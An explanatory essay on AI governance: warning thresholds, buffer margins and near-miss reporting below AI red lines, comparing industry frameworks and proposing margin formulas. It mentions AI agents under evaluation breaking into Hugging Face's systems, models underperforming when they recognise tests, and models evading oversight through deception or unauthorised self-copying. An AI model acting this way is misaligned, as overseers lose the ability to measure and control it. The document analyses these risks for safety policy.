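# Warning thresholds, buffer zones and near-miss reporting below AI red lines

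## What warning thresholds, margins and near misses are

An AI red line is a capability, behaviour, use or level of risk that an agreement or policy forbids outright. A warning threshold is a measurable level below that line. When a model reaches it, certain duties begin, although nothing forbidden has happened yet. The distance between the two is the margin, or buffer, and regulators can measure it in capability, computing power, risk or time. A near miss is an event that crossed no red line and did little or no harm, but could have crossed one or done serious harm if one more safeguard had failed or luck had been worse. Nuclear inspectors, airlines and bank supervisors have worked with versions of these ideas for decades. They are newer in AI, where companies have written most thresholds for themselves.

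Suppose states set a red line by banning any AI model that lets a novice, someone with no laboratory training, build a biological weapon. Well before a model could take a novice from first idea to finished weapon, it would probably be able to help with some of the steps, for instance by explaining why an experiment had failed. An ability like this, which people expect to appear before the dangerous one, is called a precursor capability. A regime could test for it and set a warning threshold, a score at which the developer has to act, perhaps by telling a regulator or by guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely. The margin is the gap between helping with some steps and helping with all of them.

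Nobody can yet say how large that separation is. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, found in its preliminary report that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. The panel said it is still poorly understood how far this raises the real danger from non-state groups, and under what conditions.

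### Capabilities and events

A threshold concerns what a model can do, which testers assess by giving it tasks, usually before release. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone misuses the model. A near miss is an event that happened, so it becomes known only if someone notices it and is willing to report it.

In the running example, a near miss would occur if the filter that blocks dangerous biology questions failed over a weekend and a user with no training got usable answers on several steps of the work, but the plan stopped only because a supplier refused an order. No one would be harmed, and the red line would not be crossed, because the model cannot take a novice the whole way. But one safeguard would have failed, and only one other would have held. The model's test scores would not change, so a regime that watches only thresholds would miss the episode. Conversely, a new model can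 cross a warning threshold in the laboratory without any unusual event in the outside world.

In an incident, unlike a near miss, the AI system caused or contributed to actual harm, but the boundary can be awkward. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was an incident, but many people have also read it as a sign of something worse to come. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief on the case, the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together that summer in a real system and not in a laboratory. A capability test covers only the second of these conditions. The Panel's most immediate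 lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which no test score for the model would have revealed.

### Why a single line works badly

A regime that only forbids the dangerous thing, without warning thresholds or margins, relies on tests that can mislead. The Panel's preliminary report lists several ways this happens. A model may have memorised the answers during training, which makes it look more capable than it is. Many tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Models can also increasingly tell a test from ordinary use, and may then score below their real ability. This last error is the dangerous one here because it can hide a breach. In a hypothetical case where the red line is 80 points on a test and repeated runs vary by five points either way, a model that scores 77 may already be over the line, but its developer has no duty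 to act if that line is the only threshold.

Safeguards also take time, because developers have to build the filters, secure the servers and check that both work. A developer who starts only when a model crosses the line is in breach until that work is finished. Models also keep improving in the meantime. The Panel cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. Biological skills may not grow at the same pace, but the figure illustrates how little of a margin may remain by the time the safeguards are ready.

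Finally, some breaches cannot be undone. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but, as the Panel notes, it cannot take back weights it has published for anyone to download. In the biological case, the harm could spread even after the model was gone. The Panel describes a general form of this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

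Warning levels below a red line also have drawbacks. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, argues that red lines are feasible because they are the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. Each level below the line gives negotiators another number to dispute, and a developer may come to treat everything under the lowest level as safe. These seem good reasons to have few levels but weaker reasons to have none, at least where a breach is permanent.

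### What companies and ministers promised in Seoul

The closest thing to an international text on AI thresholds is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which dates from May of that year. In it, 16 organisations made voluntary promises about their most capable models. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. Others joined later.

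Each company committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would explain how it chose them and give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. It would also assess whether a model had breached the thresholds, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". The company would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the risk remaining after safeguards was below the threshold. If no safeguards could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

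A Seoul threshold limits the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A company could therefore train a model able to guide a novice through every step of building a weapon and still keep its commitment, provided it believed its filters and security were good enough. The company makes that judgment itself. Under the outright ban in the running example, the same model would be a breach however good the filters were.

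The promise to monitor how close risks are to a threshold is an early form of warning threshold, but it carries few specific obligations. The signatories fixed no unit for closeness and no size for any margin. The special procedures they promised begin when risks "meet or exceed" a threshold, and being near one triggers nothing in particular. The companies also promised to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would share more detailed information with trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate". The commitments set no deadline for disclosure and name no event that a company must report. A developer whose model came very close to its threshold could arguably tell no one and still comply with the letter of the text.

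Experts have asked for more than that, but mainly for action after a breach. Most participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) agreed that a company should publicly disclose the breach of any threshold and inform key stakeholders. They did not agree on what else it should do. The survey's summary also warns of a conflict of interest, in which a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below the threshold.

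A day after the companies made their promise, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and India, joined the European Union in making their own in the Seoul Ministerial Statement (reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. One capability they named, which is very close to the running example, was the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Another was the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, such as by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work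 on severe AI risks* described this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

Companies were to say when a risk becomes "intolerable", whereas ministers were to say when it becomes "severe". Neither group proposed a two-level system with "severe" as the warning and "intolerable" as the prohibition, although the two terms could support one. The ministers agreed on a plan of work but set no levels. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

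More than two years later, there were still no shared thresholds. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their internal risk thresholds. But the developers still defined those thresholds themselves, "without standardized evaluation or external verification". Government experts mostly received whatever test data the developers chose to share. The Panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, so it did not propose any thresholds. It concluded that rapid, coordinated international action on shared standards could reduce risk by preventing a race to the bottom between companies and between countries.

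### The campaign for an agreement by the end of 2026

The Global Call, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, and leaves the choice of particular lines to scientists and diplomats.

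One of its illustrations is a ban on deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". The scope of this ban depends on the verb "facilitate". On an ordinary reading, a model that helps with some of the steps towards a biological weapon facilitates its development, so the warning in the running example would already be a violation. The ban also covers only deployment, so a developer could lawfully keep such a model in the laboratory. Nobody can measure a model's distance from the line until negotiators settle where it is and whether training or only release can cross it.

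The organisers' suggested route was more modest than their headline, because even if all had gone well, it would have led to the start of treaty talks by December 2026 rather than a treaty. States might endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July might produce a document defining them. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

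As of early December 2026, states have concluded no general agreement on AI red lines. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to *begin* discussions on a multilateral framework for AI risk, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted states to develop the framework within a year, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported, but he leaves office at the end of December. On 24 November, he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such a framework could include both red lines and warning thresholds, or neither.

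AI gets wide attention at the United Nations, but US opposition is an obstacle to international red lines. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's debate in September, up from five statements four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Earlier that month, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). But President Trump used his speech to the Assembly to reject outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). American companies build many of the most capable models, so an agreement without the United States would leave out much of what it was meant to cover.

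Narrower prohibitions have a mixed record. The Global Call's organisers point out that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The campaign also cites autonomous weapons as an example, but UN talks on them ended in November 2026 with a decision to hold more talks and no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

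Washington and Beijing did agree in September 2026 on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a dialogue on AI, scheduled for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, described the Chinese statement as light on details. The channel covers incidents and sets no limit on model capabilities. Guterres, too, asked in Barbados for more openness about "serious incidents and near misses". Governments may find it easier to talk about what has already gone wrong than to agree on a test score, because talking about incidents requires no common method of measurement, though a single bilateral channel is weak evidence for that. The UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance will meet in New York in May 2027, with the Panel's next annual report before it.

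## Choosing what a warning threshold measures

To set a warning threshold below a red line, a regulator needs a measure of how close a model is to that line. The main candidates are the computing power (compute) used in training, scores on tests of precursor capabilities, an estimate of the harm a model could cause, the model's observed behaviour, and the rate at which AI is improving. These measures become known at different times and to different people.

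| Measure | When it becomes known | Who can check it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Whoever can see the chips or the cloud bill | The same compute buys more capability each year |
| Test scores on precursors | During and after training | Anyone with access to the model and the same test | Scores depend on the testers' effort, and a model may hold back |
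| Estimated risk | After testing, once someone has modelled the attack | Anyone can redo the sums, but few can check the inputs | A precise figure can rest on guesses |
| Observed behaviour | In tests and after release | Outside testers, then mostly the developer, who holds the usage records | Training can change the behaviour and leave the ability |
| Rate of AI progress | After several models have come out | Anyone with public scores and release dates | It registers a change late |

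Only compute gives warning before the model exists, which helps explain why some laws rely on it. But compute is an input, and a threshold set in raw compute misses gains in how efficiently developers use it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from Anthropic in which developers use three times as much compute and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain. The threshold would register only the threefold increase in compute. It would also miss the compute a model uses while it works. On a simulated company network that testers use to measure hacking skill, models gained up to 59% when they could use 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. A threshold based on test scores therefore means little unless the rules also fix how much compute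 the model may use on the test.

Some companies set limits on behaviour. Under xAI's framework, as described by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. A developer can meet that limit by training the model to refuse, but the model keeps the knowledge, and anyone who removes the refusals can get it back. The same framework requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* treats honesty as an early warning for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its own abilities. This seems reasonable, though a model that recognised the test could be honest until it was over. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*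 (2026) considers both behaviour and ability, and argues that loss of control arises only when a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the evasion of monitoring occur together. It scores 13 models this way and concludes that more realistic simulations are still needed.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes how a developer can use estimated risk and test scores together. The developer first sets a maximum level of risk, then models how the harm would come about. From that risk model, it derives a test score that serves as a proxy for the danger and a measure of how well the safeguards work. The developer uses the risk estimate to set the threshold and the scores to check whether an AI model has reached it.

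### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and Tracked levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, shows how a company can build a margin into its testing. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the minimum capabilities a model without safeguards would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. DeepMind may still release a model that has reached one of these levels if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, so the levels are not red lines.

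Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", which test the model against specific threat scenarios. The testers try to add the tools and computing time that people would probably give the model in real use. They then compare the results, expert opinion and other evidence with an alert threshold set below the Critical level. DeepMind sets this threshold to flag that a model may reach the Critical level before the next full assessment. For later versions, the company first checks whether capabilities have risen materially, sometimes with a lighter set of automated tests, and does not repeat the full assessment every time. The margin between the alert threshold and the Critical level therefore has to cover any progress that might occur between full assessments.

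When a model reaches the alert threshold, DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the Critical level and what risk it poses, then writes a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards, such as tighter security for the weights, monitoring and checks on users. But if DeepMind finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the Critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. DeepMind can also adjust the threshold, or test more often, if progress is so fast that the margin no longer looks adequate.

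There is a decent case for this flexibility, because any initial alert threshold is partly a guess and staff will ignore an alert that every model triggers. But the company whose model triggers the alert also decides whether it set the threshold too low, and it brings in outside experts only "as needed". That may be tolerable in a company's own policy, but it would be a serious loophole in an agreement between states.

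Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the Critical ones. DeepMind's post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) describes them as a way to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". There are two so far. A model reaches the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm. A model reaches the one for stealth and situational awareness if it understands its own circumstances, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

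An alert threshold and a Tracked level both lie below a Critical level, but in principle a model could reach either without the other. An alert threshold is set to give warning before a model reaches the Critical level. It marks no particular danger, and reaching it leads first to an investigation. A Tracked level marks a smaller harm that matters in its own right. A model that reaches one needs safeguards, and DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company. At a Critical level, DeepMind also requires a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough in its setting. In the running example, a model would reach the alert threshold if it helped with so many steps that its successor might help a novice with every step towards a weapon of mass casualties. It would reach the Tracked level if it could already help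 the novice with every step of a much smaller attack.

### Yellow lines

Chinese researchers call their warning thresholds yellow lines. The term comes from *Towards AI-45° Law*, a position paper by Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The paper describes a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, where a 45-degree line represents the two improving at the same rate. Models whose capability outruns their safety drift towards the lower right, where the red lines are. These cover autonomous replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The yellow line comes before them, as an early warning. Models need only basic testing until they reach it, and stricter assurance once they pass it. The paper did not set the line's position, which it left to a future scientific consensus.

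On this graph, a developer can move a model back from the yellow line by making it safer without making it less capable, which a threshold on capability alone doesn't allow. In this respect the yellow line is closer to the Seoul commitments, which also count the risk that remains after safeguards.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, developed the idea into a risk management framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report, applied the framework's first version to sort models into green, yellow and red zones in seven areas of risk. The analysis behind the lines between zones has three parts. The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including any oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a malicious user, a careless operator or the model itself.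 The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen, and abilities whose absence would prevent the harm get the most weight. In the running example, these might be a public chatbot with weak filters, a novice with a grudge, and skill at working out why experiments fail. If the developer restricted the chatbot to vetted laboratories, the same skill might no longer cross the yellow line.

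Version 2.0, from 2026, retains the red and yellow lines. It has six stages, from identifying risks to governing them, and sets red lines for cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). For a model in the yellow zone, Version 2.0 relies on checking users' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model.

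None of those safeguards works once a developer publishes the weights, so Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote the companion framework for open-weight models. It sets a lower warning threshold for these models, so a capability safely below the threshold in a hosted model may be above it in an open-weight one. Assessors also have to consider both what the model does on release and what it could do if a well-resourced group trained it further.

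Tse and colleagues also weigh a fourth factor, societal resilience, which includes whether DNA suppliers screen their orders. A model crosses the threshold when the other three factors together exceed what society can absorb. This is a persuasive account of risk, but it means that a model can be above the threshold in one country and below it in another, even though its weights can be sent across the border in minutes. The companion also recommends a holistic judgment rather than a separate test for each factor, and two careful reviewers could easily reach different conclusions.

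### Standardising the precursors

The British government has recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Pistillo (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* that company policies fail this test. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's old phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", which reasonable people could read differently. Pistillo would replace such phrases with a standard list of "precursory capabilities".

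Precursor capabilities are skills a model must have before it can perform the dangerous action. Experts would break each high-impact capability into a chain of these skills, from the most basic to the most dangerous, and the later ones could serve as "penultimate redlines". Each company would then identify the precursors it considered unacceptable without protection, and commit in advance to what it would do if it found one. Developers could start the list of precursors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A standards organisation, preferably an international one such as ISO, would then take over the list and bring in governments and academics.

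Pistillo concedes that an ISO standard usually takes about three years. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will double five to nine times before the standard appears. Experts may also never agree on which skills lead to catastrophe, and defining the existing phrases better might be easier. Pistillo proposes starting with whatever experts already agree on and letting a small consortium move first, as one did with SERT, a standard for the energy efficiency of servers. That precedent is not very reassuring, because engineers already knew what energy was and how to measure it, whereas AI experts still disagree about what to measure.

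If a precursor is necessary for a dangerous capability, a model that lacks the precursor cannot have the capability, but a model that has the precursor may still be far from developing the capability. Testing for precursors is therefore better for ruling out a dangerous capability than for warning that one is close. Even ruling one out depends on the assumption that precursors appear first, which some researchers doubt.

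### Converting company wording into common units

Anterola and colleagues make the same complaint about wording, but they try to translate the thresholds companies already have. For cyber attacks, OpenAI's "High" threshold describes what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while DeepMind's describes a result, additional expected harm on a severe scale. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching DeepMind's, and an outsider would struggle to say which company was stricter. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

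Their common unit is expected harm. For each kind of attack they calculate

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the harm with the model minus the harm without it.

Take ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals seize a network and demand payment. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. They then suppose that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed:

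0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

Adding nine other kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion a year if the model is open to the public. They assume that publishing the weights would double the harm, and that strict vetting of users would cut the ransomware part to 0.9% of its value, or about $108 million. Their benchmark is the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53, although the law applies that figure to a single incident, not a year's total. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level to bring the yearly total below $1 billion.

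The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it relies on weak inputs. The 60% success rate comes from ten attempts on the simulated network, six of which completed the attack. When Anterola and colleagues multiply estimates for each phase of a similar attack, they get 8.4%, and they acknowledge the sevenfold gap. At 8.4%, the ransomware figure falls from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The calculation also applies the 60% rate only to the extra attempts. If existing criminals used the model too, that rate would apply to 55,000 attempts, and the added harm would be $32 billion. Anterola and colleagues say they assumed the number of attempts and the effects of vetting.

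Sensibly, they do not make the trigger depend on the dollar figure. Their lowest cyber threshold is reached when a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance. To guard against a fluke, they require the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a statistical range around the success rate, to be above zero. But it is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so the rule doesn't guard against flukes. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would be better, because a model given ten attempts would then have to succeed at least twice.

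The method failed for biological attacks. Ransomware is common enough to count, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that *N* is effectively zero, nobody has observed *P* for a complete attack, and *h* is a hypothetical number of casualties. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no past attacks to check their estimates against.

Existing tests don't measure how much AI raises the overall chance of a successful biological attack. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from the idea to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. AI has helped most with the stages that depend on information. The harder stages are getting materials, preparing the agent and delivering it, which require physical access or practical skill. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting through the planning stage from 50% to 100%. The overall chance doubles, but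 further help with planning can't raise it again, and it remains tiny if the later stages are very hard. A high score on a knowledge test is therefore weak evidence about the chance of completing every stage. Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model helps experts, come closest to covering all the stages, but other groups cannot replicate them. Laboratory automation is also weakening the physical barriers, so they will not offer the same protection indefinitely. Anterola and colleagues specify what a biological threshold would need, chiefly expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages, but they don't propose a number without that evidence.

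For AI that automates AI research, no single route leads to harm, so the method measures speed. Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the rate of progress over a year, and OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several" means three, the two add the same amount of extra progress:

(2 − 1) × 12 months = (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

The proposed common threshold is progress at five times the trend for at least three months. Progress means a company's gain on an index that combines many benchmarks, and the trend has to come from a fixed past period. Otherwise a steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline, and progress might never reach the threshold. At Anthropic's estimated trend of about 16 points a year, a company would have to gain about 20 points in three months. Mythos Preview came out at 2.7 times the trend.

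This threshold gives a late warning, because it is crossed only after fifteen months of normal progress have happened in three. The calculation is also backward-looking, because the model that makes the jump was not yet available to speed up the research behind it. A company could lower its measured rate by delaying a release. The wording is deliberately the least demanding that all three companies could accept, which makes agreement easier but delays the warning further.

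### Tests for a measure that rival states could share

If the United States and China had to agree on whether a model had reached a warning threshold, they would want their testers, working separately from the same instructions, to get the same answer. The agreement would have to specify the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and how to treat borderline results. Training compute could meet this standard if both sides could inspect the records, and so could a test like the simulated network attack. An estimate of expected harm could not, because changing a single assumption changes the ransomware figure so much. A holistic judgment about a society's resilience could not meet it either.

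Checking a warning threshold should not require either state to hand over what it most wants to protect. Published models are easiest to check, since anyone can download and test them. With a closed model, either the developer has to let a rival's testers in or both sides have to trust someone else to run the test. Biology tests are harder still, because sharing the questions could spread dangerous knowledge and let developers train on the answers, but if one side keeps them secret, the other cannot check the test.

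The measure also has to work when a developer wants a low score. Counting the highest score that either side's testers can obtain under the agreed rules would partly solve this, because careless or half-hearted testing by one side could not hide a capability. It would not help if the model deliberately underperformed for all testers. Neither side alone should be able to move the threshold, as DeepMind can, or change the baseline of a trend.

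A test that both sides can repeat is still useless if it measures the wrong thing. Anterola and colleagues use three criteria that would also suit an international test: the best models must not already score near full marks, independent groups must have replicated the results, and the score must track the danger. Their simulated network attack came closest to meeting all three, but it lacked independent replication. No biological test both met all three criteria and covered the whole chain.

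Someone would also have to write the instructions. In China, much of that work would probably involve TC260, which formulates many of the country's technical AI standards under its internet regulator (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Pistillo's proposal names American, European and British standards bodies but no Chinese one. Working through ISO could bring both countries in, but it would take the usual three years unless their testers first agreed on a single narrow test. Cyber attacks look like the better place to start, because a model can attempt the whole task on a simulated network without harming anyone.

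## Deciding how wide the margin should be

The margin below a red line has to allow for tests that may understate what a model can do, and for the model's improvement between tests and while its developer builds safeguards. Regulators do better to size these two parts separately, because different measures reduce them. More thorough testing reduces the allowance for test error, but the allowance for improvement shrinks only with more frequent tests, faster preparation of safeguards or a promise to stop at the warning threshold.

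### The allowance for error

Factory inspectors have a simple rule for the first problem. Suppose a steel rod may be no thicker than 10.00 mm. If about 95% of a gauge's readings fall within 0.02 mm of the true value, that 0.02 mm is the gauge's expanded uncertainty, and the inspector accepts only rods that measure 9.98 mm or less:

acceptance limit = tolerance limit − expanded uncertainty

The strip between the two limits is a guard band. It places the burden of uncertainty on the manufacturer, who loses some good rods, and keeps most of the bad ones from reaching the customer.

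Nuclear engineers add a second margin for delay. A reactor must never exceed certain safety limits, such as a maximum pressure. Pressure can keep rising for a moment after a shutdown begins, so engineers calculate a lower value at which the shutdown has to start. They then set the trip setpoint, the instrument reading that triggers the shutdown, lower still to allow for instrument error. An AI regime needs both allowances, but its delays last months.

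Fisheries offer a precedent closer to an agreement between states. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic, estimates a limit called Blim, the weight of spawning fish below which a stock may fail to replenish itself. It then calculates a precautionary level, Bpa, above the limit:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the uncertainty in the estimate of the stock, on a logarithmic scale. The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and is chosen so that a stock estimated to be exactly at Bpa has about a 5% chance of already being below Blim. With σ = 0.2, Bpa is about 1.4 times Blim.

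The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which covers fish that migrate or straddle the edge of national waters, requires its parties to set such reference points for each stock and to decide beforehand what they will do if a stock passes one. When a stock approaches a reference point, the parties must act to keep it from passing. The treaty requires a very low risk of passing a limit but leaves numbers such as 1.645 and the value of σ to scientific advice. An AI agreement could divide the work the same way, with the acceptable risk in the treaty and the arithmetic in a technical annex that experts update. The experts would have a harder job than fisheries scientists, who can check their estimates against decades of surveys and catches.

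The nearest AI equivalent is in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025). It describes two ways to apply a threshold to a trial of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The developer can require either the average improvement or the upper end of its confidence interval to be below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is an improvement of 15 percentage points, and a trial finds 10, with an interval from 2 to 18. The model passes under the first rule but fails under the second. When the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues advise more work with a larger sample. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the width of the interval. If the average stayed at 10, the interval would then run from about 6 to 14, and the model would pass under both rules.

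The second rule seems clearly better for a red line, because the first doesn't reward a developer for running a precise trial. But a confidence interval reflects only chance variation, not poor prompts or a model holding back, so a regulator has to judge how much margin to add for both.

### The allowance for growth

Let *E* be the time between tests, *L* the lead time for safeguards and *D* the time in which the capability doubles. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test. Nobody notices until the next one, by which time the capability has grown by a factor of 2^(*E*/*D*). The developer then starts work on safeguards while continuing to improve the model, which multiplies the capability by another 2^(*L*/*D*). The test may also have understated the true capability by a factor *u*. The model stays below the red line throughout only if

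warning level × *u* × 2^((*E*+*L*)/*D*) ≤ red line

so the highest safe warning level is

warning level = red line ÷ (*u* × 2^((*E*+*L*)/*D*))

Suppose a developer tests every three months, needs six months to prepare safeguards, and uses tests that may be wrong by a factor of two. If the capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, in those nine months. Doubling that to allow for test error means setting the warning threshold at the red line divided by about 9.5. If the capability doubles every seven months, the divisor is about 4.9. The UN's scientific panel cited a range of four to seven months, so uncertainty within that range alone can nearly double the margin.

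The formula needs a capability that testers can measure on a scale and a fairly steady doubling time for that capability. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses for software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the model should succeed half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023, and every 196.5 days over a longer period.

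Suppose a red line banned any model with a time horizon on software and hacking tasks above 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. With the same assumptions as before, the warning level would depend on the doubling time as follows.

| Doubling time | Divisor | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.9 | 33 hours |
| 196.5 days (METR's longer trend) | 5.3 | 30 hours |
| 130.8 days (METR's trend since 2023) | 8.5 | 19 hours |
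| 4 months | 9.5 | 17 hours |
| 65.4 days (the trend since 2023 at double speed) | 36.5 | 4.4 hours |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, which is why the last row is so far from the others. There is some reason to take that row seriously. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation that Cotra's colleagues at METR carried out inside Anthropic. They found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast on an internal index of capabilities in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide range around "twice", from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't narrow it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI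 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

If we assume that time horizons sped up in step with that index, the divisor would be about 13 at the low end of the range and 156 at the high end. A divisor of 156 puts the warning level at about one hour. GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, so it would have set off the warning more than a year ago, as would every leading model since. The formula also treats *D* as constant. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, the doubling time will shrink during the lead time, and even a margin based on the latest figure will be too narrow.

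A promise to stop helps much more than a better estimate of *D*. If the developer stops improving the model when the warning comes, the lead time drops out of the formula, and the divisor at METR's 130.8 days falls from 8.5 to 3.2. With the pause, the divisor would be 8.5 at three times that speed, so in this example a reliable pause would make up for a threefold acceleration. The pause would not be a perfect safeguard, because users can find better ways to use a model that is no longer training.

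### How good the inputs are

The doubling time seems to be the more solid of METR's numbers. METR bases a task's length on the times of people who completed it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in those times and for people who tried and failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, though a 10% change would still move the divisor from 8.5 to somewhere between 7.5 and 10. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which makes *u* = 2 look reasonable or slightly low. Some of this error would cancel if negotiators defined both the warning and the red line as readings on the same set of tasks, but not if they chose 160 hours because they thought a real month of expert work was dangerous.

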